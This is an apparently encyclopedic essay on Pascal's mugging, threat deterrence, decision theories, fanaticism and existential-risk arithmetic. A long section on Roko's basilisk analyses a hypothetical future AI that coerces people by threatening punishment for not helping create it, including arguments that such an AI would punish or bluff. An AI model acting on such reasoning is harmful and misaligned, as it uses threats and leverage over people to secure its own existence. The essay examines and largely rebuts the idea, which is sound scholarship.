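Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* uses stochastic dominance to limit the influence of tiny probabilities without rounding any of them to zero. One act stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The tails ticket pays less if the coin lands heads, but it gives the same chance of at least $1 and a better chance of $2. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated act is irrational, and Tarsney proposes that every other act is permissible.

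On its own, this permits far too much, such as preferring a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives to a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. But people who care about the total value of the world are very uncertain what that total is, whatever they do. Tarsney shows that this background uncertainty makes many more acts dominant.

An act with an even chance of saving two lives or losing one can dominate doing nothing. Let the background total be the value the world would have without the act. For any level of total value, the act makes the world reach that level if it succeeds and the background total was less than two lives short of it. The act makes the world fall short of the level if it fails and the background total was less than one life above it. If the agent's credence is spread smoothly enough over possible totals, the background total is more likely to lie in the first range, which is twice as wide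 as the second. The act then raises the chance of reaching every level, so it dominates doing nothing.

The effect is much weaker for long shots. Tarsney supposes that the agent is 95% sure that the background total lies within a range 1,000 lives wide, and compares two gambles with doing nothing. Each has a 0.5 chance of costing one life:

| Possible gain | Chance at which expected value favours the gamble | Chance at which the gamble dominates |
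|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 0.25 | about 0.2523 |
| 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | about 0.0030 |

For the modest gamble, the two rules almost agree. For the long shot, dominance requires a chance about twelve times as high. When the alternative is a sure gain of s, no prize is large enough to make a gamble dominate if its chance is below roughly

s ÷ (interquartile range of the background)

where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the agent's distribution. These results assume that the distribution doesn't thin out too quickly at its ends, as a bell curve does.

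The same reasoning applies to threats. In the running example, obeying loses 10 units, so s is 10:

| Interquartile range (units) | Rough threshold | What the agent may do at a credence of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | Obey or refuse |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | Obey or refuse |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | Only obey |

In the first two rows, a bigger threat makes no difference, so the mugger can't persuade the agent by raising the number. Tarsney's threshold applies to sets of outcomes, so dividing a risk into one-minute periods doesn't make it disappear. The threshold also depends on what the agent would lose by obeying, so an agent may ignore a remote threat when that loss is large but not when it is almost nothing.

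The dependence on background uncertainty is stranger, because an agent that becomes less sure how many happy beings live in distant galaxies might suddenly have to pay someone who makes a far-fetched threat. Tarsney thinks that people who care about the whole universe should be very uncertain about its value, and admits that they may therefore have to accept some gambles with chances of one in a billion or less. He regards this as a discovery about those gambles rather than an objection to the theory, because he thinks the case for rejecting dominated acts is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such small chances.

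### Which rules a finite agent can use

A bare threshold is the easiest rule to apply because the agent can judge each threat separately. It estimates its credence in the threat and ignores the threat if that credence is too low. But judging threats separately also prevents the agent from noticing that its credences in the threats it has dismissed add up to 10%.

Tail discounting and stochastic dominance depend on totals, which an agent can estimate without going through the endless list of threats, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which. For example, the agent can estimate how likely it is that any hidden power will punish it for keeping its wallet.

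For stochastic dominance, that one estimate can be enough. Obeying can't raise the chance of reaching any level of value by more than the agent's total credence in powers that punish refusal. Losing 10 units lowers the chance of reaching some level by at least about 5 divided by the interquartile range. If the total credence is below that figure, obeying doesn't dominate refusing, and the agent may refuse. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the harms, so it works even when they have no upper limit and their expected total is undefined, a case where expected utility theory gave no answer. But the estimate may be unreliable. With an interquartile range of 10⁹ units, the agent needs to be confident that its total credence is below about five in a billion.

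Kaczmarek's rule and Martin Smith's let an agent deal with whole families of threats together. The agent can recognise that a story depends on magic without asking what the magician wants or how many people he threatens. Under Smith's rule, it can then ignore every threat in that family, including those nobody has thought of. Under Kaczmarek's, it must also judge that its credence in all the magical models together is very small. Clatterbuck's rule doesn't require a list of threats either, but the agent has to recognise that it can't tell which choice the remote dangers favour, and the mugger will insist that it can tell from his testimony.

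Apart from Monton's, these defences show at most that an agent may refuse a mugger, so an agent could accept any of the others and still pay every mugger it met.

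## Does a policy of refusing threats work, even against Roko's basilisk?

An agent that pays every mugger it meets gives other people a reason to become muggers. If everybody knows the agent always refuses, they have no such reason, and it may receive fewer threats. This defence relies on how an agent's way of choosing affects those who might threaten it, and doesn't dispute the size or probability of the threatened harm. It also supports refusing every time, whereas most rules for ignoring small probabilities only permit refusal.

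### What a threatener can gain

Suppose that a threatener gains 10 units if the victim complies, and loses 3 units by carrying out the punishment. If the chance of compliance is q and the threatener always punishes a refusal, making the threat has an expected value of

10q − 3(1 − q) = 13q − 3

Threatening therefore pays only if q is above 3/13, or about 23%.

| Chance that the victim complies | Threatener's expected gain |
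|---|---|
| 0% | −3 |
| 10% | −1.7 |
| 23.1% | about 0 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 10 |

The victim can deter threats without refusing every time, but must refuse more reliably when the threatener has more to gain from compliance. The threatener expects to benefit from a threat when q, the probability that the victim complies, exceeds c/(g + c), where g is the threatener's gain from compliance and c is its loss from punishing. If c is 3 units, raising g from 10 units to 1,000 lowers this threshold from 23% to about 0.3%.

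The harm to the victim doesn't appear in this formula. Threateners name an enormous harm because they expect it to make compliance more likely. The mugger gains nothing by adding another arrow to 3↑↑↑↑3 if the victim will refuse whatever the number is.

A mugger that never intends to punish anyone loses nothing when a victim refuses, so it gains from bluffing at any q above zero. A policy of refusing won't stop bluffs as long as other people still pay, but a bluff doesn't hurt anyone who ignores it.

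The policy also protects the agent only if threateners know about it. Suppose that 30 people in a town of 100 would comply and that a threatener can't tell which. Threatening everybody earns him an average of 13 × 0.3 − 3 = 0.9 units per person, so he does it and punishes the 70 who refuse. If eight of the 30 start refusing too, his average falls to −0.14 units and he has no reason to threaten anyone. Refusing therefore also helps protect the neighbours, but somebody who refuses in secret may bear the punishment without deterring anyone.

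The policy is attractive for a finite agent because it takes little effort to apply. The agent has to recognise that a demand rests on a threat, but it doesn't have to estimate the harm, assign a credence or search for opposing threats. It decides once, and that decision also covers threats that nobody has thought of yet.

### Where deterrence runs out

Deterrence reduces the expected harm of refusing, but the threatener can offset this by threatening a greater harm. Suppose that an agent chooses its policy before any threat arrives and expects to face one threat like the stranger's, with a harm of 10¹⁵ units and a probability of 10⁻¹² of being real. A policy of paying loses 10 units. If a policy of refusing would dissuade 99.9% of the powers that would otherwise make real threats, the probability falls to 10⁻¹⁵ and the expected harm falls from 1,000 units to 1, so refusing is better. With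 a harm of 10¹⁸ units, however, the same deterrence leaves an expected harm of 1,000 units, and paying is better again. A reputation for paying would attract more demands, but the resulting loss is limited, so a large enough imagined harm would still outweigh it at the same probability.

Some punishers don't respond to incentives. If a threatener enjoys punishing people and gains 3 units by it, the expected value of the threat is 10q + 3(1 − q), which is positive even when nobody complies. A god who punishes unbelievers because he thinks they deserve it isn't trying to get anything from them, and neither is a demon who punishes people for eating breakfast and has never told anyone about it. A being with unlimited magic might also lose nothing by punishing (c = 0), in which case any chance of compliance makes a threat worthwhile. An agent needs some other defence against all of these punishers.

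An agent that refuses threats but accepts good offers also has to tell them apart. Bostrom's mugger threatens nobody, since he promises Pascal happy days in return for the wallet. Yudkowsky's mugger could easily say instead that 3↑↑↑↑3 people are about to die in an accident outside our universe and that he will rescue them for five dollars. The expected utility calculation would be the same, but a rule against giving in to threats would no longer apply.

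One possible way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask what the other party would have done if they had known the agent would never pay. A mugger who would then have left his victims alone is making a threat, while a rescuer who found them already in danger is making an offer. The agent can't apply this test to a stranger's unverifiable story, because it doesn't know the stranger's motives.

Ordinary morality doesn't draw the line very clearly either. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong discussion, gives two borderline cases. Someone who wants a divorce, and would otherwise go through with it, may accept money to stay faithful. Selling food to a poor family is ordinary trade, but it becomes extortion once the family is so poor that the seller ought to give them the food. The commenter concludes that the difference depends on how people expect each other to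 behave, or on how they ought to behave. A finite agent may therefore have to make a moral judgement before it can apply its simple rule.

If an agent commits to refusing every threat, a threatener can likewise commit to punishing every refusal, even when punishing no longer gains him anything. If both keep their commitments, the threatener loses 3 units and the agent suffers the harm. Each wants to make its commitment known first so that the other gives way. Their incentives don't determine who should give way, so a refuser has to hope that its policy is the more credible one.

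### Refusing after the threat has arrived

A reputation for refusing is useful before anyone makes a threat. It is less clear why an agent should still refuse after receiving a real threat if nobody else will ever learn how it responded.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. Paying a blackmailer can't undo the blackmail, so an agent that follows this theory pays whenever the demand is smaller than the harm it would prevent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends an alternative called functional decision theory, on which the agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. This can change what the agent should do, because other people may be able to predict that output. If a blackmailer picks only victims he expects to pay, he will probably never threaten an agent whose procedure is to refuse.

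Whether refusing really leads to the better outcome depends on how good the blackmailer's predictions are. Suppose that he demands $1,000, that he can do $1,000,000 of damage, and that he approaches only the people he predicts will pay:

| How often he predicts wrongly | Average loss for people who pay | Average loss for people who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | $990 | $10,000 |
| 1 time in 10,000 | about $1,000 | $100 |
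| 1 time in 1,000,000 | about $1,000 | $1 |

Refusing is the better policy only if the threatener makes a mistake in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases, roughly the demand divided by the damage. In the running example, the threatener can make at most one mistake in 10¹⁴ cases, which matches the credence the agent needed to refuse in the original calculation. Functional decision theory therefore gives the agent a new reason to refuse, but very large harms still influence the decision.

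The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed an earlier paper on the theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, set out his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone with a secret indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer who is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting people offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing would send no useful signal. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and he thinks the victim should obviously pay.

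Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Followers of functional decision theory have the advantage of seldom facing blackmail, but once a blackmailer has arrived, followers of causal decision theory do better because they lose a dollar instead of being ruined. Schwarz thinks a theory should do well across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he expects causal decision theory to do better by that standard.

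One commenter objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail a refuser, so a refuser could never be ruined. Schwarz answered that his predictor is fallible. Another reply, from LessWrong, was that the victim might exist only inside the blackmailer's prediction, where refusing would prevent the real blackmail. Schwarz said that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. That answer seems right for an ordinary blackmailer, who predicts people from their habits, but less obviously right for one who can simulate a whole mind in detail.

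Functional decision theory also has a technical problem. To evaluate refusing, an agent that will pay has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz points out that nobody has a good account of what would follow from such an impossible supposition. Supporters of the theory accept that this is its main open question.

Pride is another way to become somebody who refuses. Schwarz suggests that a person with a strong sense of pride might rather ruin both the blackmailer and themselves than submit. Refusing is then the better act under causal decision theory, and blackmailers will avoid that person too. But pride works against the mugger only up to a point. In the running example, giving in would have to feel worse than a loss of 990 units, and if the mugger raised the harm a thousandfold, worse than a loss of nearly a million.

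People could also bind themselves in advance. In 2022 Schwarz described a proposal to turn oneself into an agent who blindly makes the choices successful agents make. He traces functional decision theory and several similar theories to the further idea that such an agent could make those choices deliberately. A causal decision theorist can endorse binding oneself without accepting these theories, because adopting a policy now can affect the threats people make later.

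### Roko's argument

Roko's basilisk is an acausal threat, meaning that it would work only through the victim's own reasoning about what the threatener would do, without any communication between them. A LessWrong user called Roko proposed it in July 2010. The name refers to the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument supposedly puts a person in danger. The argument goes roughly as follows:

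1. People may one day build an extremely powerful AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky had proposed this goal under the name "coherent extrapolated volition".
2. Such an AI could do an enormous amount of good, so it would prefer to have come into existence as early and as surely as possible.
3. People living before then could help by giving money to reduce the risk that humanity dies out first.
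4. They would give more if they foresaw that the AI would punish them for not doing so.
5. An AI that used Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, might therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who knew about these risks and gave less than all their disposable income.
6. The people in most danger would be those who had thought about this argument, since they are the ones who could foresee the punishment.

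A simpler case shows how the threat could in principle work across time. Alice lives before Bob, a computer program, and has an exact copy of his code. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice can read this before Bob exists, so she has a reason to leave him the money even though he has never spoken to her. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't punish her for a decision already in the past. Alice could read that in the code too, so she would keep her money.

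Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that anyone should give in to one, as Rob Bensinger explains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Other LessWrong users promptly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that people on the site believed in the basilisk, and some described the basilisk as an argument for donating to AI research. Bensinger says those accounts never cite anyone using it that way. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was shocked that somebody who thought they had found a harmful idea would publish it. He hadn't thought Roko's scenario was correct, but he had worried that some variant of it might be dangerous.

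### Why the AI would have little reason to punish

By the time the AI exists, everybody who was going to help create it has already done so. In the earlier example, the AI has either received its 10 units or it hasn't, and punishing people would only use up another 3. An AI that followed causal decision theory would therefore leave them alone.

An AI that followed functional decision theory might still punish people if their earlier decisions really depended on its policy. Even then, it would do better to let people believe in the punishment without carrying it out:

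| The AI's policy | Gain if people can't detect a bluff | Gain if people can detect a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Punish those who didn't help | 13q − 3 | 13q − 3 |
| Bluff | 10q | 0 |

If half of the people would help because they feared punishment, a successful bluff would be worth 5 units and real punishment 3.5. The AI has a reason to punish only if people in the past could tell a bluff from a real threat accurately enough for the difference to affect their choices. Alice could do this because she had Bob's code, but nobody has the code of a future superintelligence.

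Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that timeless decision theory requires two agents to know a great deal about each other before they can cooperate, even when both are trying to. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to blackmail by a future AI, even if they wanted to. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, quotes this explanation in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) and adds that a person who vaguely imagines an AI isn't simulating it well enough to make a specific deal with it. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying.

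A policy of refusing further weakens the AI's motive. One participant in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong thread, recommends ignoring acausal blackmail because, as with ordinary blackmail, nobody gains by threatening a person who reliably refuses. Another thinks human laziness is protection enough, since hardly anyone would change how they spend their money because of such an argument. If so, q is close to zero and the punishment would be a waste. The refuser is also in a better position than someone facing an ordinary blackmailer, because no threat has arrived and there is no visible harm that a payment would prevent.

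Some people have suggested threatening the AI in return. A participant in the thread describes a commitment to create thousands of other AIs that would punish the first if it tortured any simulated person. The thread's author objects that this would mean creating minds in order to punish them, which is much the same as what makes the basilisk objectionable. It would also start the contest of rival commitments that a simple refusal tries to avoid.

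### A version with simulations

The same thread tries to revive the argument without an acausal bargain. In this version, beings fill the universe with simulated people, each of whom is wondering whether to create such simulations, and then torture those who decide not to. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers the question in the world as it appears to be, while nearly everybody does in the simulated world. Anyone who considers it therefore seems to have evidence, by a factor of 10,000, that they are in a simulation.

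A factor of 10,000 isn't much for a hypothesis this improbable, since it only raises odds of one in a trillion to one in 100 million. The author admits that the same reasoning would favour any hypothesis on which most minds have exactly one's own thoughts, and might lead to solipsism. In the comments, the author considers another view of such evidence, on which each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is oneself, so thinking about the question is no evidence at all.

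The author then suggests that an inclination to answer "no" might be further evidence of being one of the simulated people who will suffer. A case called XOR blackmail shows why an agent shouldn't choose an act just because it would be good news. A homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

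- The house has no termites, and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the owner will not pay.

Anyone who receives the letter and pays can be sure that their house is sound, but paying doesn't make it sound. If 10% of houses have termites, owners who would pay lose $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for owners who would refuse. Both causal and functional decision theorists refuse. Likewise, answering "yes" to the question about simulations can't turn a simulated person into a real one.

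Answering "yes" might still spare a simulated person the torture, so the scenario remains a speculative threat of the usual kind. But other beings could just as easily torture the people who answer "yes", and a participant in the thread says that all the objections to Pascal's wager apply. The torturers' supposed motive is also rather weak. They torture others because they fear that they are simulations themselves and will suffer the same fate if they don't. Fear is their only reason, so a being that refuses to act on it has no reason to start.

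### Which basilisk?

Even if a future AI wanted to punish people for past choices, nobody knows which choices it would punish. Two AIs with opposite goals might each punish anyone who had helped the other. An AI that cared about people might punish those who had rushed to build it before it was safe, or those who had given in to basilisks. This is the cancellation argument again, and it has the same weakness, which is that one demand may be more likely than its opposite.

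In 2026 one LessWrong user argued that the basilisk's demand is more likely than the opposite demand. Almost any AI would want to exist, whatever its other goals, so many more AIs would punish people for hindering their creation than for helping it. The user added that Roko's post had made the simplest version famous, so people and AIs who thought about acausal threats might converge on it. Unlike Pascal's mugger, the basilisk might appear on this planet within a few decades and wouldn't need magic.

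The last point is fair, because a powerful AI is far more plausible than an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, and an agent can't dismiss the basilisk just for being outlandish. The argument from self-preservation is weaker. The reply that something that doesn't yet exist can't want to exist doesn't quite answer the user, because an AI that does exist could wish that people had created it sooner. But such a wish doesn't show that the AI would use any resources to punish people afterwards. It also doesn't make clear how to comply, because helping one group of developers may delay the AI that a rival group would have built. The fame of Roko's version is also poor evidence, as it is for any frightening story.

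In a longer post answering several standard objections, the same user argued that a person doesn't need a detailed model of a superintelligence, because only a small part of its mind would bear on whether to punish, and a human can follow that part of the reasoning. If the AI could discard the conclusion, the user argued, then the human was wrong to think the reasoning sound. A defender of the usual view can accept this and say that the human probably was wrong. Someone who has worked out why an AI might punish people hasn't worked out whether it would find a reason not to, and the advantage of bluffing is such a reason. One participant in the discussion said that anyone who relies on informal philosophy without mathematics is nowhere near able to tell a bluff from a real threat, and that the AI would know this.

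The user also doubted that rival AIs' threats would cancel each other out, because agents that can make acausal threats might also be able to make acausal agreements and settle on a common demand. Perhaps they could, but humans wouldn't know what the AIs had agreed on, and the AIs might equally have agreed not to threaten anyone. Another participant pointed out that the threat also needs some coordination among humans. People would have to set out to build an AI that punishes those who didn't help, rather than some other kind. Otherwise, there would be no particular reason to expect one.

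The user's remaining complaint was that LessWrong users agree that the basilisk doesn't work but disagree about why. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the argument needs an AI that follows the right decision theory, gains from punishing, doesn't prefer to bluff, and makes a demand people can identify. Critics can disagree about which of these conditions fails and still each have a good reason to reject the argument.

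Like the mugger, the user can insist that even a small remaining probability matters if the harm is great enough. But the user still has to show that helping to build such an AI would lower the risk of punishment. Helping might raise the risk, since the AI can't punish anyone unless somebody builds it. Roko himself opposed its creation for this reason.

### Norms among distant agents

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks stories about basilisks are misleading about how acausal agreements would work. In the essay that Raemon quotes, he argues that distant civilizations would have little reason to simulate one another in detail, because they could reach agreements with much less computation by writing out arguments or proofs.

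Payor's lemma shows how such a proof can avoid circularity. Let x be the statement that everybody in a group cooperates. Suppose we can prove that they will all cooperate if they can prove the conditional "if there is a proof of x, then x is true". Then x follows by the lemma, so they do all cooperate, and nobody has to simulate somebody who is simulating them.

Critch also expects any civilization that makes such agreements to deal with very many others, so it would do better to follow norms that most of them could accept than to bargain with a single frightening partner. He thinks these norms would resemble familiar moral rules, particularly rules about respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. If so, a basilisk would be breaking rules that other powerful agents have an interest in upholding.

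This idea is attractive but far from established. The lemma shows that certain agents can cooperate, but it doesn't show that they would agree to forbid extortion. One critic of Critch's essay suggested that most of the agents involved might be AIs that other civilizations had created by accident, whose values would be hard to guess. The LessWrong user who defended the basilisk in 2026 worried that humans might be too simple for the norms to protect, much as people exclude animals from their own agreements. Critch strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't discover and obey the norms automatically. His account makes it less reasonable to fixate on one hostile agent, but the case against the basilisk doesn't depend on his account.

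The case depends on human ignorance, which wouldn't protect everybody. A commenter on Raemon's post agrees that extortion between humans and future AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that advanced AIs, once they exist, might know enough about one another to make acausal threats credible.

### When more analysis feeds the fear

According to Raemon, the moderators of LessWrong hear about once a month from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something like it. Other users used to explain why the threat doesn't work, and the frightened person would reply with a special case that the explanation hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, no explanation is quite enough, because the person still wonders whether they have misunderstood it. Looking for a complete refutation seems to keep the worry going.

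Raemon suggests that anyone who has been distressed about the basilisk for more than a week should consider why they are thinking about it. They may be responding sensibly to an important question, or they may find it interesting. The idea may also have frightened them and started a spiral of anxiety that no longer has much to do with finding the answer, or they may already have been anxious for some other reason and attached the feeling to the basilisk. Raemon thinks the last two explanations are more likely for people in distress, but admits that it is hard for them to tell which applies.

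There is also a simple argument for no longer thinking about acausal threats. If they can't affect humans, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. If they can, thinking about them in more detail presumably makes a person more vulnerable. More thinking of this kind is also unlikely to improve the choice. It might reveal a useful precaution, but nobody has identified one.

Raemon's practical advice is mostly about ordinary health, such as getting enough sleep, eating well, seeing friends and exercising, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, Raemon recommends asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety, and guesses that this would be relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. A therapist may also help, or a self-help book on cognitive behavioural therapy if finding a therapist is too hard. Raemon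 calls all of these first guesses, and hasn't seen anybody go from very worried to not worried.

Friends sometimes dismiss the subject, which can leave an anxious person feeling unheard. Raemon suggests telling a friend that a philosophical thought experiment has been causing anxiety, and asking them to take it seriously for one or two conversations of a couple of hours, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. The limit makes it easier for the friend to agree, and a gap between the conversations gives the person time to absorb the first. Talking face to face or by video is probably better than writing, because part of the purpose is to feel that things are normal. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously as an idea, and says they aren't worried about extortion and mostly get on with their daily lives.

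## Which improbable dangers still deserve attention?

An agent that ignores Pascal's mugger and Roko's basilisk still has to deal with asteroids, engine failures and close elections. A given flight will almost certainly land safely, and a given vote will almost certainly change nothing, yet few people want pilots to skip their training or citizens to stop voting. A justification for ignoring speculative threats is too broad if it also covers these cases. Anyone who offers such a justification must also answer the philosophers who think vast stakes should govern choice, however improbable they are.

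### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Fanatics, who would accept every one of the devil's swaps, think that a large enough finite prize, however unlikely, is better than any sure good. Few philosophers defend this view, and most who do defend it only because expected value theory implies it. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for it without assuming that theory.

He imagines a donor with $2,000. The money will certainly save one life if it goes to malaria nets. The donor could instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future of the universe. There is a tiny chance that this donation will make the difference to the research succeeding and eventually make infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the nets would save a billion people.

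This conflicts with Wilkinson's own intuition, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also answers Monton's point that people live only once. He argues that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different agents, so if everybody takes long shots, some will succeed. That argument works for unrelated long shots, but not for a million donors who all back positronium, because they will all fail together if the universe has the wrong structure.

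His better arguments concern what people must accept if they reject fanaticism. One relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same number. Suppose somebody would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough others, but wouldn't give up saving 1,000 lives for the same chance of saving any number. Multiplying the values in the first choice by 1,000 reverses the preference, which violates the principle. Agents with bounded utilities are in this position.

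An agent could keep the principle by refusing the one-in-a-trillion chance even when the sure good is trivial. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one beats a trivial prize at the higher one. Agents who treat probabilities below a threshold as zero are in this position. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that an agent can let the weight it gives to probabilities fall smoothly to zero, so that the value of a chance at any particular prize doesn't change suddenly at the threshold. But the essay concedes that any chance above the threshold still beats any chance below it, and that a large enough prize makes the difference enormous again.

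Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before they give to charity, since their ranking of two gambles can depend on how well life went there. More strangely, some of them decline to prefer the long shot now, even though they know they would prefer it if they learned more, whatever they learned.

These are serious difficulties, but fanatics have their own. For example, a fanatic who owns a St Petersburg gamble would pay to avoid an offer they could decline for free. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism are problems only for the less plausible moderate views, and that the more general difficulties affect fanatics too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes an intermediate position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive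 forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

Even if Wilkinson is right about fanaticism, it doesn't follow that the victim should pay the mugger. The principle compares a sure good with a gamble that yields nothing if it fails and whose probability is fixed before anyone names the prize. But a mugger's victim may lower their credence as the threat grows, and may think that unseen powers are just as likely to punish payment. Fanaticism rules out bounded utilities and fixed probability thresholds as general defences, but it doesn't rule out these objections to the mugger's probabilities.

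### Bostrom's argument from the size of the future

Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue about Pascal and the mugger, has also given the best-known argument for caring about minute changes in probability. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, discusses existential risks, which threaten to end humanity's story early or ruin its prospects for good. He assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He also assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

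10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million.

A bolder estimate, in which future minds run on computers, gives 10⁵² lives. Bostrom supposes that this figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, and concludes that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, though his inputs actually give 10³⁰. His rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, though he allows that other moral aims matter too.

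Unlike the mugger's threat, the danger that concerns Bostrom is not, in his view, remote. He reports that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, though he acknowledges that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. The tiny number in his argument is how much a donor or a project changes that risk.

Anyone who thinks that creating a happy person is less important than saving an existing one can reject the argument at its premises about value. Others accept those premises and dispute the size of the future. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates are inflated, beginning with the way they treat risks in later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it may still die out in the next one or the one after. With a constant risk of 1% per century, it can expect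 to last about another 100 centuries, not ten million. Using Bostrom's billion people at a time, the results are roughly:

| Risk in later centuries | Expected future lives | Value of a 10⁻⁸ reduction now |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100,000,000 lives |
| 1% per century | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| 10% per century | 10¹⁰ | 100 lives |
| 1% chance of no risk, otherwise 10% per century | 10¹⁴ | 1,000,000 lives |

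The last row contains the usual reply. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if the model has only a 1% chance of being right. Thorstad quotes this argument in *Epistemics (Part 10)* and calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit". He complains that people who use it assign a modest-sounding probability without offering substantial new evidence for that probability.

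The complaint seems fair, because Bostrom's Pascal made the same mistake by settling on a credence before hearing the offer. A 1% credence in a future of 10¹⁶ lives doesn't justify a 1% credence in a future of 10⁵². But Chappell's side can offer some reasons to take the larger future seriously. For example, settlements on several planets would make it harder for one disaster to kill everybody. The dispute is then about how strong those reasons are, which is an ordinary question about evidence.

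Bostrom also warns that a reassuring estimate may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts some danger at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 100,000. A mugger could try the same argument, since physicists might be wrong about magic. But discovering that they were wrong would barely support his particular story, so the chance of it being true would still be minute.

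### Engines, buildings and votes

Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, thinks people working on a danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening are wrong to worry that they have fallen for Pascal's wager. He points out that sensible people spend a great deal of effort on much smaller risks.

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance that a failure leads to a fatal crash at well under one in a million flights. Even so, airlines use planes that can land with one engine out. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. Skipping one of these briefings would almost certainly do no harm. Buildings similarly collapse perhaps once in a million years of use, because designers, builders and inspectors each make a collapse slightly less likely. Nobody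 regards a thorough inspection as giving in to Pascal's mugging.

Voting involves even smaller chances. Lewis cites work that puts the chance of casting the decisive vote at k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the election is. If the better government is worth b dollars to each person, and the population is about as large as the electorate, the expected benefit of a vote is

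(k/n) × (n × b) = k × b

With k = 5 and b = $200, a vote has an expected public benefit of $1,000 whether a country has a million voters or 100 million, although the chance of casting the decisive vote falls from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20 million. An agent that ignored every chance below one in a million would have this reason to vote only in the smaller country.

As with the leverage penalty, the probability falls exactly as fast as the stakes rise, but here this is not an assumption because the number of voters determines both.

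Lewis proposes that a chance of one in a million or more should never prompt worries about Pascal's mugging, though he doesn't claim that every smaller chance should. He roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of injury, so someone who did it daily for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being hurt. Because small risks accumulate, he suggests that a risk is worth considering if at least one reasonable way of dividing it gives a chance of one in a million or more.

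An obvious objection is that looking both ways takes no effort. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes the same point about seatbelts and bicycle helmets, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use in a similar argument for concern about the far future. In the essay's view, wearing a seatbelt is more like picking up a free lottery ticket than sacrificing something important. Airline safety is a better example because it is expensive. But none of these cases shows that people should give up everything for a one-in-a-million chance. Lewis allows that airlines may spend too much on safety, but he says this would be because the costs exceed the expected benefits, which people can recognize without a special rule against small probabilities.

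### Kosonen on discounting and the far future

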